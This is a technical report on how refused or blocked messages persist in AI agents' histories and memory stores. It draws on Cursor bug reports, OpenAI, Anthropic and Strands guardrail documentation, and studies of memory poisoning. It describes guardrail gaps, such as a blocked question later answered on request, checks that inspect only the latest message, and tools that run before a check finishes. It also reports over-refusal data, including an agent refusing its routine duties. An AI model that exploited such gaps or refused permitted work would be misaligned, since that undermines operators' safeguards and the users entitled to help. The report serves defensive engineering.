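# How refused or blocked interactions can still alter AI agents with persistent memory

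## How an agent stores past interactions and what refusals and filters stop

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, sending email or searching the web. Many agents also keep records of earlier work so that users don't have to explain the same project or preference twice. When the model refuses a request or a filter blocks its answer, this stops the unwanted response but does not by itself delete the text that prompted it. That text may stay in the conversation, a file or a database, and the agent may read it again minutes or months later.

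In this report, a refusal is when the model itself declines a request. A guardrail is a check outside the model's own judgment, and a block is its decision to stop a message, a response or an action. Residue is anything from a refused or blocked interaction that a later step can read. Refusals and blocks look alike to a user. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how many of a system's refusals really come from its guardrail. It identifies blocks by matching the guardrail's fixed message, which replaces whatever the model would have answered. The model's own refusals were harder to classify. In 259 of 5,000 responses, one automated judge flagged a refusal while another flagged harmful content, because the model had declined and then partly answered anyway.

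### How the context comes together

A language model does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next. Apart from its training, it has only its context, which is the text supplied with each request by the surrounding program, often called a harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes thirty design decisions from building one. In Joshi's account, the harness builds each request to the model, runs the tools the model asks for, decides what needs permission and stores the conversation. It treats the model's reply only as a request, which it may or may not carry out.

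Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the assembly of the context as a function:

$C = A(I, H, p, q)$

Here $I$ stands for the developer's instructions, $H$ for the history of the present session, $q$ for the new input and $p$ for the stored material the system has retrieved at this step. A session is one run or conversation, after which the agent's working context disappears. Persistent memory is anything that survives the session and can enter a later context. Xie and colleagues use a capital $P$ for that whole store and a small $p$ for the part that reaches the model. A sentence in $P$ can influence the model only once the harness or the agent itself fetches it, so it can sit there for a year without effect.

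Memory also has a writing side. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of work since 2022, describes a loop in which each step produces a new memory from five things:

$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$

The formula for updating memory uses the old memory $M_t$, the input $x_t$, the agent's action $a_t$, the feedback $o_t$ from its surroundings and any reward signal $r_t$. Because the input and the action are separate terms, an update can use a message even if the agent's only action was to refuse it.

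Whether an agent stores a refused interaction depends on what controls writes to its memory. Du distinguishes fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns, from designs in which the model chooses when to call memory tools, and from trained policies. A fixed rule will summarise refused turns along with the rest unless someone has written an exception. What the agent stores also affects what it does next and therefore what it stores later, and Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

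### Four places where text can remain

Agents most commonly store past interactions in the conversation history. Anthropic's developer interface keeps no history by default, so *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request. A message that the model refused therefore goes back to the model on the next turn, unless the developer's application removes it. A beta feature can hold a thread on Anthropic's side, but the thread expires five minutes after the last request.

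OpenAI's toolkit for building agents automates the same job. According to OpenAI's *Sessions*, the software fetches the stored history before each run and puts it in front of the new input. After the run, it saves the user's messages, the model's responses and the tool calls. The developer has to call a separate operation to remove the latest item or clear the whole history. OpenAI calls this stored history a session. It can be kept in a database file and outlast the program that created it, which makes it persistent memory in the sense used here. In the code editor Cursor, a fault kept blocked messages in the conversation history.

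Memory files are plain text that an agent reads at the start of a session or while it works. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes, with an index named MEMORY.md. The main CLAUDE.md files load at the start of every session, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index. The agent opens the detailed notes only when it needs them. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the only record of the conversation it came from is gone.

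*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its experiments on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, separating files that enter the context automatically from files that enter only if the agent follows an instruction to read them.

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of records, and its contents reach the model only through a lookup. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual design. The system splits past dialogue by turn, session or topic, and a language model extracts facts from each piece. When a question comes in, the system finds the stored entries most similar to it and adds them to the question. The store usually holds a paraphrase of the original message, and deleting that message from the history does not change any facts already extracted from it.

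Finally, user profiles are stored facts, preferences or summaries about a person that shape later responses. Gadgil and colleagues mention hosted chatbots that keep such facts across conversations as objects the platform manages. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, lists persistent profiles and long-term preferences among the uses of memory. A product can load a profile into every context or search it when a question seems to call for it, so the term "user profile" does not specify how often the model receives the profile's contents.

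Software makers often keep these stores apart. Agno's *Sessions and memory*, a guide to another agent framework, separates what was said in a thread from what the agent knows about the user. OpenAI's example *Enabling Long-Term Agent Memory with Oracle AI Agent Memory* (July 2026) likewise saves conversation history through one mechanism and durable findings through another. An operator who clears the conversation history may therefore leave the agent's other stored information in place.

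### One interaction, step by step

Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a set of checks in a Python framework, describes a typical order. An input check examines the user's message before the model runs. If the model asks for a tool, one check examines the request before the tool runs, and another examines the result before the model reads it. An output check then examines the finished answer. The agent can write to memory at several points in this sequence.

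| What stops the interaction | What it prevents | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input block, before the model runs | Any response and any tool call | The user's message, if the application has recorded it |
| Refusal by the model | The answer or action that the model declines | The message, the refusal and the effects of earlier tool calls |
| Tool block, before the tool runs | That one action | The model's request for it and the rest of the run |
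| Output block | Delivery of the final answer | The message, whatever the tools did and any note already saved |

Every row is more complicated in real products. For example, OpenAI's toolkit runs input checks alongside the model by default to save time, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools when the block arrives. Developers can make the model wait for the checks instead. Pydantic also offers a parallel mode, but its tools wait for the result of the check. So when an input is blocked, the agent may have done nothing, or it may already have sent an email.

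Pydantic also documents a case in which blocking a message leaves secrets in the history that would otherwise have been removed. A developer can chain two input checks, one that removes passwords and keys from a message and a second that rejects forbidden topics. The cleaned version replaces the original in the history only if the whole chain finishes, so the original stays there if the second check blocks the message. Pydantic advises putting the redacting check last where this matters.

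Pydantic's input check examines the new prompt on the first request of a run and treats the history that the application supplies as trusted. A message that the check blocked yesterday can therefore pass uninspected today if the application includes it in the history. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a different limit. When several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

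When a model refuses a message, it has already read that message and often other material too. Some harnesses save time by starting simple read operations before the model has finished its reply. Joshi describes a possible failure in which the early read runs, the reply then ends in a refusal, and the harness records the read as "not run". This leaves a false entry in the agent's own record of what it did.

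An agent can usually continue after a tool call is blocked. In Pydantic's framework, a notice of the block replaces the tool's result, and the agent can explain the problem or try another way. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked what agents did after a block in one test of a guardrail named AttriGuard. The guardrail blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent later completed an action that the user had authorised. It also blocked nine legitimate actions by mistake, and the agent did not recover the authorised result in any of those runs. These counts are small and cover behaviour within a run, not across sessions, but they show that a block affects what the agent does next.

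Tool checks also have gaps. OpenAI's apply to functions that developers define, but not to the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or operating a computer, any of which can change what is on disk. In either framework, a check on a tool's result happens after the tool has run.

The output block comes last, so more of the interaction's effects are already in place when it runs. It cannot recall an email or undo an edit. If the application streams its answers, parts of the text may reach the user before the full answer has been checked. An output check can also stop an action without changing the stored record that led to it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still held withdrawn policies, and compared an output filter with filters on the memory store. The store filters kept withdrawn records from the agent, while the output filter checked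 the action the agent chose after reading them. Because the output filter leaves the record in the store, it has to catch the record's effects every time.

Claude Code's agent writes its memory notes during the session, so a note can be on disk before there is a final answer. OpenAI's toolkit saves the history after the run. An extraction step like the one in *Rethinking How to Remember* works from dialogue that has already taken place. None of these memory writes has to wait for an output check, and a later block does not reverse them.

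### A withheld reply and a saved note

Suppose an AI office assistant has an output check that withholds home addresses. A separate memory step reads each conversation once it ends and adds facts about the user to a profile. On Monday an employee writes that she has just moved to the Lisbon office, and asks for a colleague's home address so she can post him a birthday card. The model finds the address in a staff directory and drafts a reply. The output check withholds the draft, and she sees a short notice instead.

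The block works as intended, and the address never reaches her. The memory step then reads the conversation and saves a note that she works in Lisbon. On Tuesday she opens a new session and asks for a good time to call the Toronto office. The harness loads her profile, and the assistant suggests 3 p.m. Lisbon time.

This note is true, and she would probably want the assistant to keep it. It got into the profile because the output check examined only the reply, while the memory step examined the conversation. A false statement in the same message could have been saved the same way. If the withheld draft also stayed in the history, a poorly designed memory step might have saved the address too. If the developers had set the memory step to skip any conversation containing a block, it would have saved no note on Monday, and the assistant would have had to ask where she was.

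### Prompt injection and its stored form

Much of the research on this subject concerns deliberate attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's context so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text arrives as the user's input in direct injection, and through something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, document or email, in indirect injection. Xie and colleagues point out that this distinction concerns only how the text arrives. Either kind can end with the session, or can enter persistent memory and affect a later one.

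Like Gadgil and colleagues, they compare the lasting kind to stored cross-site scripting. In cross-site scripting, a website includes an attacker's text in a page and the visitor's browser runs it as code. In the reflected form, the site returns the text in its response to a single request. In the stored form, the site saves the text, perhaps as a comment, and serves it to everyone who opens the page afterwards, which can be long after the attacker has left. An instruction in an agent's memory works similarly, because the harness or the agent may bring it back into any number of later contexts.

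The comparison is useful but inexact, because a browser reliably runs the code it receives, whereas a model may ignore an instruction, question it or follow it only some of the time. A memory system may also summarise the attacker's text, and Xie and colleagues count an attack as a success if the text's influence survives, even if none of the original wording does. They divide the process into four stages at which an attack can fail (injection, persistence, incorporation into a later context and activation) and measure success at each one.

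### Four outcomes

The cases in the rest of this report fall into four groups:

1. A refusal or block stopped the interaction, and nothing from it remained where a later step could read it.
2. A refusal or block stopped the interaction and residue remained, but no later effect followed.
3. A refusal or block stopped the interaction, residue remained, and it changed what the agent did later.
4. Nothing refused or blocked the interaction at all.

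Inspecting an agent's memory is not enough to tell whether the residue there affects its behaviour. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a source had the authority to set a rule, whether the agent retained the rule, and whether it adopted the rule in a later decision. The test first exposes an agent to an unauthorised instruction and checks its memory. It then removes the original text and starts a new session with an ordinary task. An agent can retain a rule and never act on it. But a finding of no later effect applies only to the sessions someone examined. The file is still there, and the result might differ with another task or a weaker model reading the same file. Showing that residue did change something also requires a comparison, ideally with the same task run without it.

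Much of the published work on memory poisoning, which means getting false or malicious content into an agent's persistent memory, belongs in the fourth group. In these experiments, the agent accepts a message or reads a document, saves something from it and acts on that later, without any refusal or block. The experiments show that memory can be attacked, often how easily, and what saved text can do once it is in place. They do not show that text from a refused or blocked exchange can have the same effect. That requires separate evidence that something stopped the exchange and that its text was still stored afterwards.

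## Blocked messages kept in the conversation history: Cursor and OpenAI's guardrails

A fault in the code editor Cursor provides both kinds of evidence. Cursor's AI agent lets users attach hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work. One hook runs after the user presses send and before the message goes to the model. If the script returns an instruction not to continue, Cursor should hold the message back. A company might use this hook to keep passwords or customer records away from an outside model.

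### A blocked question about basketball

*Blocked messages (BeforeSubmitPrompt hook returns continue: false)*, a report on Cursor's support forum, gives three steps to reproduce the fault. A user set up a hook to block any message containing the word "basketball", then asked who was the best basketball player in history. The hook blocked the question. The user then told the model to answer the question above, and it did.

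Cursor sends the model the whole conversation with each request, and the blocked question was still in it. The hook let the second message through because it contained nothing forbidden. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, a hook script receives the text of the new message, any attachments, and the location of a transcript file. A script that checks only the new text, like the one in this test, cannot find a forbidden word earlier in the conversation.

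The block stopped the question, but its text stayed in the conversation history and the model later acted on it. The test has a rough control built in, because a model that had never received the question would have had no earlier question to answer. The evidence is still only a bug report, and it doesn't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary work. The user wrote that the fault affected every version of Cursor and every model, but did not list the ones they had tried.

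Cursor replied that this was a known bug and that the blocked message should not have stayed in the context. It advised users to clear the context by starting a new chat after each block until the bug was fixed. The blocked message therefore stayed in the context for one conversation, and the report has no evidence that it reached a later session or persistent memory.

A second user found the same fault in a setting where it could do more harm. *beforeSubmitPrompt hook block is broken* includes a screenshot of the hook detecting personal information. The user left the blocked message in the chat and sent a new one, and Cursor sent both to the model without anyone having to ask about the blocked message. A hook meant to keep personal data inside a company fails as soon as that next message is sent, whatever the model does with the data. The user did not report any change in the model's answer,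 so this case shows only that the blocked text reached the model.

This second report concerns Cursor 3.0.12, in a build dated 4 April 2026. The basketball thread is probably from March 2026. Cursor's reply to the second report links to it, so it was posted before that reply. Its thread number is slightly higher than that of *Cursor2.6 BUGwindows*, a thread about version 2.6, and another user on Cursor's forum called 2.6 "today's update" in a thread last active on 5 March.

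Neither thread announces a fix. In the September 2026 version of its manual, Cursor says the hook "can prevent submission" but does not explain what happens to the message afterwards. It is unclear whether current versions still have the bug.

### What the agent should know about a block

One user objected to Cursor that the workaround, starting a new chat, throws away all of the agent's context. They wanted the agent to learn why the hook had blocked a request so that it could try an acceptable one instead. They also wrote that many organisations were choosing other coding agents because of the fault, but gave no figures.

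The agent can learn that a message was blocked without keeping its text. On 17 March 2026 the developer Andrei Eternal, in *[hooks] userpromptsubmit*, added a similar hook to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A block there also keeps the message out of the history, but the script can add a note for the model. A company could use that note to explain that its rule on customer data stopped the last message, without repeating the data.

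The user who reported the basketball fault said that Claude Code did not have it. Anthropic likewise states in the manual that a blocked prompt never reaches Claude. Only the user sees the reason for an ordinary block. But when a hook stops the agent altogether, its explanation can stay in the conversation, and Claude will read it if the conversation continues.

Claude Code does leave the blocked text on the user's disk. By default, it repeats the user's message in the block notice, which it saves to the session's transcript file. A setting leaves the message out of the notice, but Anthropic warns that the text can still appear in the transcript and the prompt history, so a hook "isn't a way to keep a secret off disk". An agent with permission to read those files could in principle open them, so the text counts as residue in the sense used here. But the agent would have to read the files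 to get the text, whereas Cursor automatically sent the blocked text with the next message.

Another Claude Code hook can remove passwords or internal addresses from the agent's replies as they appear on screen, but the original text stays in the transcript and in Claude's context. A user might reasonably think a password had been removed from the conversation when it was still included in every later request.

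Cursor can load hooks written for Claude Code. A company could therefore test a hook in Claude Code, find that it works, and get weaker protection from it in Cursor.

In another Cursor bug from the same spring, reported in *Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution*, a user's hook refused permission to read a file in a neighbouring project, but the agent read it anyway. Cursor confirmed that the hook returned the right decision and that the agent did not apply it to file reads. Because the read was never blocked, the case does not show what remains after a successful block.

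### When to save a message

OpenAI warns developers against the mistake that Cursor made. Its *Quickstart* for Guardrails, a library of ready-made checks for programs that call a language model, advises developers to add messages to the conversation history only after the checks have passed. If the program adds a message first, OpenAI explains, a blocked message stays in the history and goes back to the model on every later turn. The TypeScript edition of the *Quickstart* gives the same advice and reason.

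In OpenAI's sample program, the new message travels with the request but is not yet part of the saved history. Once the call has succeeded, the program saves the message and the answer together. With the basketball question, the two orders work out like this:

| Step | Program saves the message before the check | Program saves the message after the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about basketball | The question enters the history | The question goes to the check but not into the history |
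| The check blocks the question | The user gets no answer, and the question stays | The user gets no answer, and the program drops the question |
| The user asks for an answer to the question above | The request contains both messages | The request contains only the new message |
| The model replies | It can answer the blocked question | It has no basketball question to answer |

The same order also keeps a withheld answer out of the conversation history. In the sample, one call covers the checks on both the user's message and the model's reply, and if any check trips, the program saves neither text.

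Removing a long message because of one forbidden sentence also removes anything useful in it. If the user then asks "why not?", the model has no record of what the user is referring to. The agent framework Strands can instead redact blocked input, and Anthropic tells developers to reset the context after a refusal.

A developer could instead keep the blocked message and have the check examine the whole history each time. In OpenAI's separate toolkit for building agents, the input check receives the same input as the agent, so an application that passes in the full conversation would work this way. The word "basketball" from the blocked message would still be in the history on the next turn, so the check could block a harmless question about the weather.

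OpenAI had made the mistake in its own sample code. When it added the advice to the TypeScript edition, it also revised four sample programs. One of them, a demonstration of how to detect prompt injection, had been saving the user's message before the check. It had also been saving tool results before a second check examined them, so a result flagged as an attack stayed in the history and would have gone back to the model on the next turn.

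The revised program keeps flagged results out of the history but still keeps the user's original question, which passed its own check earlier. On the next turn, the model will see an unanswered question and might reasonably call the same tool again. The tool could then return the same malicious text, which the check would have to catch a second time.

Saving a message only after a check passes also depends on the check running. If one of OpenAI's guardrails fails to run, for example because a developer misspelled a model's name, the library by default reports that the guardrail wasn't triggered and continues. The sample program would then save the message even though that guardrail hadn't checked it. In strict mode, the library raises an error instead. Cursor's and Anthropic's hooks have similar defaults. If a script that checks the user's message times out, the message goes through unless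 someone has changed a setting. These messages can also stay in the history, although they were never blocked.

### Checks that finish after the agent has started

Keeping a message out of the history does not undo anything the agent did while the check was still running. OpenAI's toolkit for agents runs input checks in parallel with the agent by default. In March 2025 a developer, rach, pointed out in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that version 0.0.7 started the check and the agent's first step together. In rach's example, an agent that manages files has a guardrail against deleting them, but the agent might delete a file before the check finishes.

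The developer proposed making the agent wait for the check to finish. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal on 1 April, replying that the behaviour was intended and that anyone who wanted the agent to wait could run the check in their own code before starting it. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer said that not waiting saves time, because if the message passes the check, the agent has already made progress by the time the result arrives.

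*Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, a later report from 2025 by adeelmc, describes a more serious problem. Using version 0.1.0, adeelmc found that the guardrail tripped and raised its error correctly, but that OpenAI's record of the run showed tools running afterwards. This suggests that an agent could not only act before the check had finished, as in the first complaint, but also continue after the check had rejected the message, presumably because the software did not cancel work already under way. The report comes from one user and one setup, and adeelmc did not describe what the tools did or whether their effects mattered later.

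In an agent with persistent memory, a tool that runs early might save a note. That note would still be in the memory file after the application dropped the blocked message and the user started a new chat. Neither developer reported a case like this.

OpenAI has since built the 2025 workaround into the toolkit as a setting, which it shows in both Python and TypeScript. It calls this mode "blocking execution", whether or not the check blocks the message. OpenAI recommends it when starting the agent would cost too much or carry too much risk, and recommends parallel checks when a fast response matters more.

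Whether a check runs before the model call or alongside it matters less in a simple program that runs its own tools. The Guardrails library lets developers do either, by placing the check in a "preflight" stage or an "input" stage respectively. In OpenAI's revised demonstration for that library, the application waits for the call to return before it runs any tool the model has requested. If a check trips during the call, some of the model's output is wasted, but no tool from that call has run.

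OpenAI recommends that a person approve tool calls for actions such as cancelling an order, editing a file or running a shell command. The toolkit records an approval request instead of running the tool, and the run pauses until the application approves or rejects the request. OpenAI also advises developers to put a check next to any tool with side effects, and not to rely only on the check at the start of the run. A check on the note-saving tool would examine the note before the agent saved it, even if the check on the user's message had not finished.

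## Refusals that lead to more refusals: Claude, Amazon Bedrock and a repeatedly tested agent

In Cursor, a blocked message that stayed in the conversation let the model answer a question it should never have received. Leftover messages can also cause more refusals. A filter that checks the whole conversation on every turn rechecks the blocked message each time, and may then block a harmless follow-up.

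### Why Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to many of its Claude models. These automated checks can stop a response before it starts or partway through. When they do, Anthropic's interface gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, although it is a block as this report uses the term.

In *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic instructs developers to reset the context after a refusal before they continue. They can remove or rephrase the message that caused it, or clear the whole history. Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset will result in "continued refusals".

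Suppose a student asks Claude how a piece of malware spreads, and a classifier stops the answer. She then asks for a title for her essay. The application sends both messages, so the classifier flags the first one again and she gets another refusal.

Anthropic's sample program clears the entire history after a refusal. This is simple and it works, but if the student had pasted in her essay, it would be deleted too. Removing only the offending message would keep the essay, but the developer would have to work out which message that was. The refusal notice can include a policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, but it doesn't identify the message.

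The reset instruction applies only to refusals from the classifiers. When Claude itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text with no special signal, so an application that resets only when it receives that signal will leave Claude's refusals in the history.

Anthropic runs the classifiers, so its warning is good evidence that some conversations keep failing without a reset, but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

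Clearing the conversation may not be enough to prevent further blocks in an agent with persistent memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks in Claude's apps review everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can set off a check. A note saved during a blocked conversation could therefore cause a block in a new one, although Anthropic gives no example of this. An application could follow the reset instruction exactly, clear every message, and still leave such a note in place.

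### A second model and a record outside the transcript

Developers can also send the refused request to a different Claude model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how its interface can do this automatically, using either a model Anthropic recommends or up to three the developer names. The second model can usually answer, which is useful because Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes stop legitimate security, biology and machine learning requests. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to change the prompt instead if it asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning.

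After a switch, Anthropic's interface records which model answered. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation go straight to that model if they still have fallback turned on. Without this routing, the developer could pay on every turn for an attempt that the classifier would predictably stop.

Anthropic keeps this record outside the conversation. It stores the model's name with a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves. In the transcript, only the answer where the switch happens has a marker, although every response includes the name of the model that wrote it. A developer who reads only the text of the conversation could easily miss the change of model.

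The hash depends on the text, so deleting or rewording the blocked message should change the hash and send the conversation back to the original model. Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly, and it warns developers that the interface may retry the original model at any time.

So the student would get her title, but perhaps from a less capable model than the one she chose. The block has changed how the system handles a harmless request without making it refuse. Claude's apps do much the same, but they show the user a notice. They then stay on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may cause another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing it.

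A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If the application streams the answer as Claude writes it, the second model receives the text written so far as context and continues from there. If the application waits for the complete answer, the interface drops the unfinished text and the second model starts afresh. In the streaming case, Anthropic tells developers to keep the partial text on the following turn but to drop the first model's unfinished reasoning and any requests it made for the application's own tools. When there is no second model, it advises discarding the partial answer.

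### Overwriting blocked messages on Amazon Bedrock

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, works with several model services, including Amazon Bedrock, which has its own guardrails. When a Bedrock guardrail blocks a message, Strands automatically overwrites that message in the conversation history. The stated purpose is to keep the old message from causing follow-up questions to be blocked too.

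The TypeScript edition of Strands Agents by default replaces the message with a short notice that the user's input was redacted. The student's question about malware would then disappear, and her request for a title would go through. Her essay would also remain, unless she had pasted it into the same message as the malware question. The model could see that something had been removed, but not what it was.

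Strands can also overwrite the model's answers in the same way, but this is off by default. Guardrails can flag answers even when they are refusals. In an example from the manual, a guardrail runs in a trial mode that logs what it would have blocked but lets everything through. The agent refuses a request about explosives, and the guardrail flags both the request and the refusal, apparently because the refusal mentions explosives. A correct refusal that stays in the conversation could therefore trigger the next check, if that check covers earlier answers.

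The overwriting went wrong when developers combined it with Amazon's long-term memory system, AgentCore. According to Strands Agents, AgentCore can learn and store a user's preferences, facts and summaries of past sessions. When the user sends a message, AgentCore adds the relevant stored material to the conversation as another message after the user's.

In *fix*, a proposed change to the Python edition, the developer giulio-leone traced the fault to the assumption that the last message in the conversation was always the user's. The code overwrote the last message, which was the retrieved material when memory was turned on.

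| Message, in order | What the code should do after a block | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| The user's blocked request | Overwrite it | Left it in place |
| Stored facts about the user | Leave them in place | Overwrote them |

This kept the text that could cause more blocks and removed text that the agent needed. For example, if the user next asked for a lunch suggestion, the guardrail might block the question because of the earlier request. If the question got through, the agent might not know about a nut allergy listed in the stored facts unless the memory system fetched it again.

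The code also passed the wrongly chosen message to the component that saves the session, so the saved copy of the conversation may have had the same error. Nothing in giulio-leone's account suggests that the underlying memory store lost anything. The account doesn't cover the agent's later turns, so the further blocks are inferred from Strands' stated reason for overwriting messages.

A small proposed fix makes the code search backwards for the last message from the user, instead of simply taking the last message. A reviewer on the project's page called the fix correct but asked for changes because the new test had accidentally incorporated an existing one. The proposal was still open in April 2026.

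It's unclear whether Strands has fixed the fault since then. The release summaries from April to 10 July in Strands Agents' *Changelog* (2026) don't mention a fix, but most of them list only about five changes, so a fix of a few lines could easily be missing. Strands Agents specifies that the TypeScript edition should replace the last user message, which is the behaviour giulio-leone proposed for Python.

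### Checking only the latest message

A conversation can also recover if the old message stays in the history but is no longer checked. Strands Agents has an option, off by default, that sends only the latest user message to the Bedrock guardrail. The reasons given for the option are better performance and lower cost in long conversations. It would also let the student continue, because the guardrail would check her request for a title but not the earlier question about malware.

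The model would still receive both messages. As with the basketball question in Cursor, she could then ask it to answer her earlier question, and only the model could refuse.

The option also narrows what the guardrail checks. During a task, the results of tool calls can come after the user's message, and the option skips them to find what the user wrote. In the Python edition, which has a similar setting, retrieved memory comes in a message that isn't from the user. A guardrail restricted to the latest user message would examine neither, so it would miss text that someone had planted in a web page or a stored note.

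Some developers regard the narrow check as a fault. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, abhisekmazumdar reported it as a problem to fix in the AI module for Drupal, a system for building websites.

Checking everything and overwriting anything blocked avoids both problems, as long as the software overwrites the right message. The Strands fault is therefore more serious than its size suggests, because a developer who chose the more careful setting and turned on memory could have ended up with both a blocked conversation and a forgetful agent.

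### Whether models refuse more after they have refused

In the cases so far, a filter scans old text and blocks again. A model might also become more cautious by itself after reading its own refusals. A research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an agent that refused its routine duties after 18 adversarial tests in six areas.

This is a single observation with no control, so a change to the model or its instructions could explain the refusals just as well. Even if the tests caused the refusals, the agent could have been responding to the attack text, its own earlier refusals, or notes it had saved about either.

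*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on this question. It placed 0 to 20 examples of refusals in the history of each of seven open models, then gave the models ordinary, legitimate agent tasks. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that each model refused.

| Model | No earlier refusals | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
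| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

One earlier refusal made little difference to most of the models, but five made both Llama models refuse about one legitimate task in eleven. The large Llama was affected nearly as much as the small one, while the larger Qwen model hardly changed, so model size doesn't explain the pattern.

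Even after 20 refusals, every model accepted at least 79% of the ordinary tasks. If 18 tests made the Cloud Security Alliance's agent abandon its duties, the effect was far larger than any in this table. I suspect that something besides repeated refusals contributed, though the agent may also have used a model that reacts more strongly than these seven.

The table compares a history of refusals with no history, so some of the increase might come from having any earlier exchange. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports relevant tests of nine commercial models, run in August 2026. The tests used 60 questions written from a template with help from language models. Each question asked for the tested model's opinion on which institution of some type deserved a particular criticism. Models often decline such questions. Each model received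 every question ten times in each of several conditions, and an answer counted only if two other models both judged that it complied.

In one condition, the model first refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic. This made five of the nine models significantly less likely to answer the question, each by at least 11.8 percentage points. But it made Claude Opus 5 16.8 points more likely to answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 10.7 points more likely. Jordan suggests that these models may treat a modest question as more reasonable after an extreme request.

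In another condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. This lowered the rate of answers in all nine models, by an estimated 17.8 points overall. An earlier exchange can therefore make a model more reluctant even without a refusal, and this may also explain part of the drop after an unrelated refusal. Jordan notes that the experiment has no condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which would separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of changing the subject.

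The effect also depended on how the two requests were related. When the refused request was a more extreme version of the question, the answer rate rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Opus 5 but fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers therefore can't assume that leaving a refusal in the context will make every model more cautious.

These opinion questions were chosen because Opus 5 sometimes declined them, so they are a poor proxy for routine work such as filing an expense report. The agent tasks in the other experiment are closer to routine work. But both experiments put the earlier exchange directly into the context, so neither shows what happens when an agent saves a refusal to memory and reads it in a later session.

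There is little other work to draw on. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) notes that studies of excessive refusal typically report overall rates without tracking how refusals develop over a conversation. Its benchmark measures whether a model becomes helpful again after the user explains that the request was harmless.

### Deleting, redacting or keeping a record

After a block, a developer can delete the message, replace it with a notice, or keep a record that the model can read. The choice affects how easily the user can continue, how the agent responds to another attempt, and what an investigator can find later.

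| What the developer does | Ordinary use | A repeated attack | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the message | The conversation recovers, but any useful text in the message is lost | The model has no sign of the earlier attempt | Nothing remains unless a separate log has it |
| Overwrites it with a notice | The conversation recovers, and the model can see that something is missing | The model knows there was a block but not what it concerned | The notice shows when, but not what |
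| Keeps the request and the refusal | Later harmless requests may fail | Some models become more resistant | The full exchange is there |

Deleting a blocked message from one agent's history may not prevent another block if the message has been passed to a second agent. In *How to handle state updates in multi-agent system?*, a question on the forum of the agent toolkit LangChain, a developer describes removing blocked messages from a supervising agent's history. The messages still reached an agent working under it, where they triggered that agent's own guardrail and prevented a proper reply. This is one developer's report.

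The best argument for keeping refusals in the context is that they can help against a persistent attacker. Jordan cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues of multi-turn attacks in several languages, in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% of conversations when the model's first response was a refusal. Singhania and colleagues only observed this difference, and the attacks that a model refuses at once may be the weaker ones. But Jordan also cites a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which adding artificial refusals to the context reduced attack success.

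*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* also finds that earlier refusals can make agents safer, though not reliably across models. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, that protection could also mean failing one ordinary task in seven.

A service can also discourage repeated attempts without adding anything to the model's context. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before Claude has written anything, in three categories where it measures few false alarms. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge works whether or not the developer has cleared the conversation.

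Original text can be kept for audit without showing it to the model. Condukt, an agent toolkit, keeps original messages in the session's stored history and, on every turn, redacts a copy just before sending it to the model. Condukt does this for email addresses and access keys, but a developer could treat blocked requests the same way. An investigator could then read the stored originals, as could any agent with permission to read the store.

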